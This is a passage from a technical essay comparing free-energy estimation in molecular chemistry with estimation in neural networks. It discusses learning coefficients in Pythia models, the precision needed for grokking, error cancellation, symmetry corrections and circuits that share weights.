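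If the compute per step and the number of steps are both proportional to the number of parameters, total compute grows with the square of the network's size. Given 6,000 GPU-hours for the transformer, a rough estimate is that a map would take about 130,000 GPU-hours for a network with a million parameters and about 130 billion for one with a billion. These figures extrapolate from a single network and could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Even if the number of steps did not grow, the billion-parameter map would take about 28 million GPU-hours.

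To compare two states of a protein, chemists rarely map its whole energy range. They usually sample just the two states and a route between them. Restricting the sampling in the same way for a network would take much less computation, which may make it feasible to compare two basins.

### Learning coefficients of language models

Pythia-6.9B appears to be the largest language model with a published local learning coefficient and a stated cost. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) cites a study of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores other models' answers. It describes the study as using either the coefficient or the susceptibility, a related quantity that measures how the sampled parameters respond to a small change in the data.

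The estimate for Pythia-6.9B used four chains of 100 steps, with 32 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, or about 26 million tokens in all. The method takes little compute because Urdshals and colleagues ran 200 steps per chain for models with fewer than a billion parameters and 100 for larger ones. Lakkapragada used 400 to 2,000 steps for his far smaller networks.

Susceptibilities take more computation. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used 16 to 40 GPUs at once for Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but did not record the total GPU-hours. Their settings for the smallest model amount to 22,000 sampling steps, while Urdshals and colleagues used 800 for a coefficient of the same model.

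An estimate that takes little compute is useful only if the sampler stays near the trained network. Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a smaller model in the same family, and found that with standard settings the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a spring stiff enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the spring and not the loss.

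They instead drew random displacements of the weights and kept only those that preserved the predictions. The average divergence from the original predictions had to stay below 0.02 nats, and no group of weights could move by more than half its typical size. Within these limits, the estimate measured curvature almost entirely. At one setting where they checked the next correction, it was 0.03% of the total.

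The estimate also kept growing as the temperature fell. In Pythia-1B it grew roughly as the 0.6 power of the inverse temperature over the coldest range examined, so lowering the temperature by a factor of 100 raised it about fifteenfold. If a fixed number of directions were constrained and the rest were flat, it would have leveled off. Without a plateau there is no single λ to multiply by ln n, so the estimate can't provide a free energy in nats.

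Urdshals and colleagues also warn that their estimates may differ systematically from the true coefficients. The temperature that Watanabe's theorem recommends did not give stable estimates, so they used nβ = 30. As an independent check, they rounded the weights and recorded how few distinct values each weight could take before the loss rose by 0.5. Models with higher coefficients needed more values, and the relation was nearly linear over selected stretches of training, with an R² of at least 0.98. This close correlation is encouraging but less surprising than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. It supports using the estimates to rank checkpoints of one model more than it supports their numerical values.

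### Precision in molecules and networks

Chemists often aim for an error below 1 kcal/mol, which at room temperature is about 1.7 nats, or a factor of 5.4 in probability. The quantities they study are not much larger. *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* gives the example of a protein whose folded state is favored by 5 kcal/mol, or 8.4 nats, so that about one copy in 4,400 is unfolded. At 10 kcal/mol, it is one in 19 million. The paper uses a generative model already trained to produce protein shapes, and computes such folding free energies in minutes to hours on a GPU for proteins of 50 to 200 amino acids.

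The measurements for networks are much less precise than those for molecules. The uncertainty is about 46 nats for a difference between two networks like Baldock and Marzari's deep network, and may be hundreds of nats for learning coefficients.

Networks have the advantage that their loss is exact, so all the error comes from sampling. A chemist's energy function only approximates the forces between atoms, and even a perfect sampler would reproduce its errors. But chemists can check their results against laboratory measurements. For networks, the main checks are guess-and-check on very small datasets and tests on deep linear networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland, and Furman and Lau, could compare estimates with exact coefficients.

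The precision needed depends on the question. Suppose we want to know how many training pairs it takes for generalising solutions to outweigh memorising ones in addition modulo 113. If memorising networks answer an unseen pair at random, each added pair rules out all but about 1 in 113 of them. This raises the free energy of the memorising region by ln 113, or 4.7 nats, and leaves that of the generalising region almost unchanged. An error of 46 nats would shift the estimate by only about 10 pairs out of the 12,769 in the full table. Even a bias of 750 nats, as in the earlier example of an ellipsoid measured with random rays, would shift it by about 160 pairs.

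Predicting waiting times requires much greater accuracy. If a network leaves the memorising solution by thermal escape, which ordinary training may not resemble, an error of 46 nats in the barrier changes the predicted wait by a factor of about 10²⁰. A useful prediction would need an error of one or two nats, about what chemists aim for.

### Cancelling shared errors

Chemists reach this precision partly by computing differences between similar systems. Suppose a drug company wants to know whether molecule B binds a protein more tightly than molecule A, which differs from it by a few atoms. Simulating each molecule as it enters the protein would be slow, and each result would carry a large error. Instead, the simulation gradually turns A into B twice, once inside the protein and once in water. The total free energy change around a closed loop is zero, so

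ΔG_bind(B) − ΔG_bind(A) = ΔG_protein(A→B) − ΔG_water(A→B).

Neither calculation on the right includes the slow process of binding. Most of the protein and water is the same before and after the change, so errors in describing them largely cancel. *Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* calls this approach well established for comparing related drugs or closely related mutants of a protein. The approach becomes impractical when the change causes a large rearrangement of the protein, which the simulation is too slow to capture.

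The gain depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If two free energies each have a standard error σ, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, their difference has a standard error of

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If the error in each estimate has σ = 33 nats, as for the deep network of Baldock and Marzari, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 47 nats when their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.99 between the errors would reduce this to 4.7 nats.

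Networks allow some of this cancellation. Two solutions of the same network share the architecture, the data and the prior, and a researcher can also use the same random numbers for both. Ji and colleagues displaced the weights along the same 256 random directions at every checkpoint they compared. They also computed the true loss and its curvature-only approximation from the same displacements. This let them detect corrections of a fraction of a percent, which the noise in independent samples would probably have hidden.

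A memorising and a generalising solution may be too different for much of the sampling error to cancel when they are compared. They can differ in most of their weights, so comparing them is more like simulating a protein as it changes shape than like replacing a few atoms of a drug. Errors that depend on the kind of solution, such as those Hitchcock and Hoogland found at very degenerate solutions, would not cancel.

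Saved checkpoints from a single grokking run offer a more promising comparison. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so their errors should correlate strongly, and a chain of small differences could link the two ends of the run. The errors would still add up along the chain, as they do between umbrella sampling windows.

### Permuted and rescaled copies

The transformer that Zhang and colleagues mapped has 512 neurons in its middle layer. Reordering them gives 512! equivalent copies of a solution, which together have a free energy up to 2,686 nats below that of a single copy. Methods that start from one trained network measure only one copy. A Wang–Landau map gives the relative volume of all copies together without having to visit each one, because they are identical by symmetry.

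The 2,686 nats cancel when all 512 neurons in each solution are in use and differ from one another, but not if the generalising solution leaves half of its neurons idle. Two idle neurons can drift until they trade places while the network stays in the same basin, so swapping them does not create a separate copy. The number of separate copies is then 512!/256!, which lowers the free energy by 1,167 nats less than 512! does. If the measured volume already includes the idle neurons' full range, a researcher who credits both solutions with 512! copies would make the generalising solution's free energy 1,167 nats too low. If the sampler covered only part of this range, the correction is smaller and hard to determine.

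This difficulty seldom arises with molecules. Swapping identical atoms usually contributes the same factor to both of the molecular shapes being compared, so chemists can mostly leave it out.

The task also makes some generalising solutions equivalent. For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of them. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. If all these choices worked equally well, their combined free energy would be 15 nats below that of any single choice. This is an upper estimate, since the particular training pairs probably favour some frequencies over others. Memorising solutions also vary, as the disagreement between independently trained networks showed, but nobody knows how many distinct kinds there are.

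Rescaled copies of a network form a continuous family, because one layer's weights can grow while the next layer's shrink to match. Furman and Lau varied the scaling factor in ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimated learning coefficient stayed the same within statistical error. They had to set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling, because the steps would otherwise have been impractically small. In an ordinary trained network the right step sizes are unknown, so the sampler has to estimate them as it runs.

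The free energy can change even when the coefficient does not. A Gaussian prior gives more weight to copies whose layers are similar in size, and a box excludes copies with weights outside it. A simple precaution is to rescale each solution to its copy with the smallest total squared weight before measuring either. This removes an accidental difference between the starting points, but the measurement still has to cover the other copies.

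### Circuits that share weights

A molecule is in one shape at a time, but a network can contain a memorising and a generalising circuit at once, so the free energy of a region is not the free energy of either circuit alone. Measuring only part of the network, or using only part of the data, might solve this.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines the coefficient in two ways. The weight-refined version samples only the weights in one part of the network and freezes the others. The data-refined version measures the loss on one kind of data. The paper applies both to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. These include induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, and multigram heads, which handle common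 sequences of tokens.

The weight-refined coefficients separated the heads into types, including induction heads and multigram heads. In the network's second layer, disturbing the induction heads affected the loss on computer code much more than disturbing the multigram heads did. This suggests that the induction heads matter more for predicting code than for predicting ordinary language.

The same idea could be applied to grokking by restricting the sampling to the weights that carry the five frequencies of the general solution, and measuring the loss separately on the training pairs and the unseen pairs. The training pairs should constrain both the weights that only store memorised answers and the weights that carry the rule, but the unseen pairs should constrain only the weights that carry the rule.

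However, the restricted coefficients of two circuits do not add up to the coefficient of the whole. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the loss (u + v)², where u and v are changes in two parameters. Each parameter has a coefficient of ½ when the other is frozen, but the coefficient with both free is still ½, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other. The model of Varma and colleagues is similar, since its training loss depends only on the combined strength of the two circuits. Adding the separate coefficients would count the same constraint twice. With 2,000 examples, each constraint counted twice would add an extra 3.8 nats to the estimated free energy.

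The error can also go the other way. Ji and colleagues consider a network whose output is a + b − ab, trained to output 1, at the solution a = b = 1. Changing either parameter alone has no effect, so both restricted coefficients are zero. Changing a by u and b by v gives a loss of u²v², whose coefficient is ½. Similarly, if a network had two circuits that fully backed each other up, freezing one would make the other look entirely unconstrained.

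Eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B were tested as a group on matching brackets. Their joint coefficient was 5.8% below the sum of their separate coefficients, so the heads shared some constraints. But removing all eight at once did far more damage than the summed damage from removing each alone. During training, changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated well with changes in the summed damage from single removals (0.71), but hardly at all with changes in the damage from removing the whole group (0.03).

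A restricted coefficient does not measure a circuit's importance either. If an output is proportional to one parameter, the coefficient is ½ whether removing that parameter changes the output slightly or completely. Across all 144 components of Pythia-1B, the rank correlation between the estimated coefficient and the effect of removing the component was 0.64 on the artificial bracket sequences and 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

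When two circuits share weights, a free energy profile along their relative strength makes more sense than a separate free energy for each. A single minimum at an intermediate strength would mean a mixture of the two circuits, and two minima would mean two separate states to compare. Umbrella sampling along the share of the output that comes from the five frequencies could produce this profile. The compute required is unknown, but the sampling would only need to cover the route between the two solutions.
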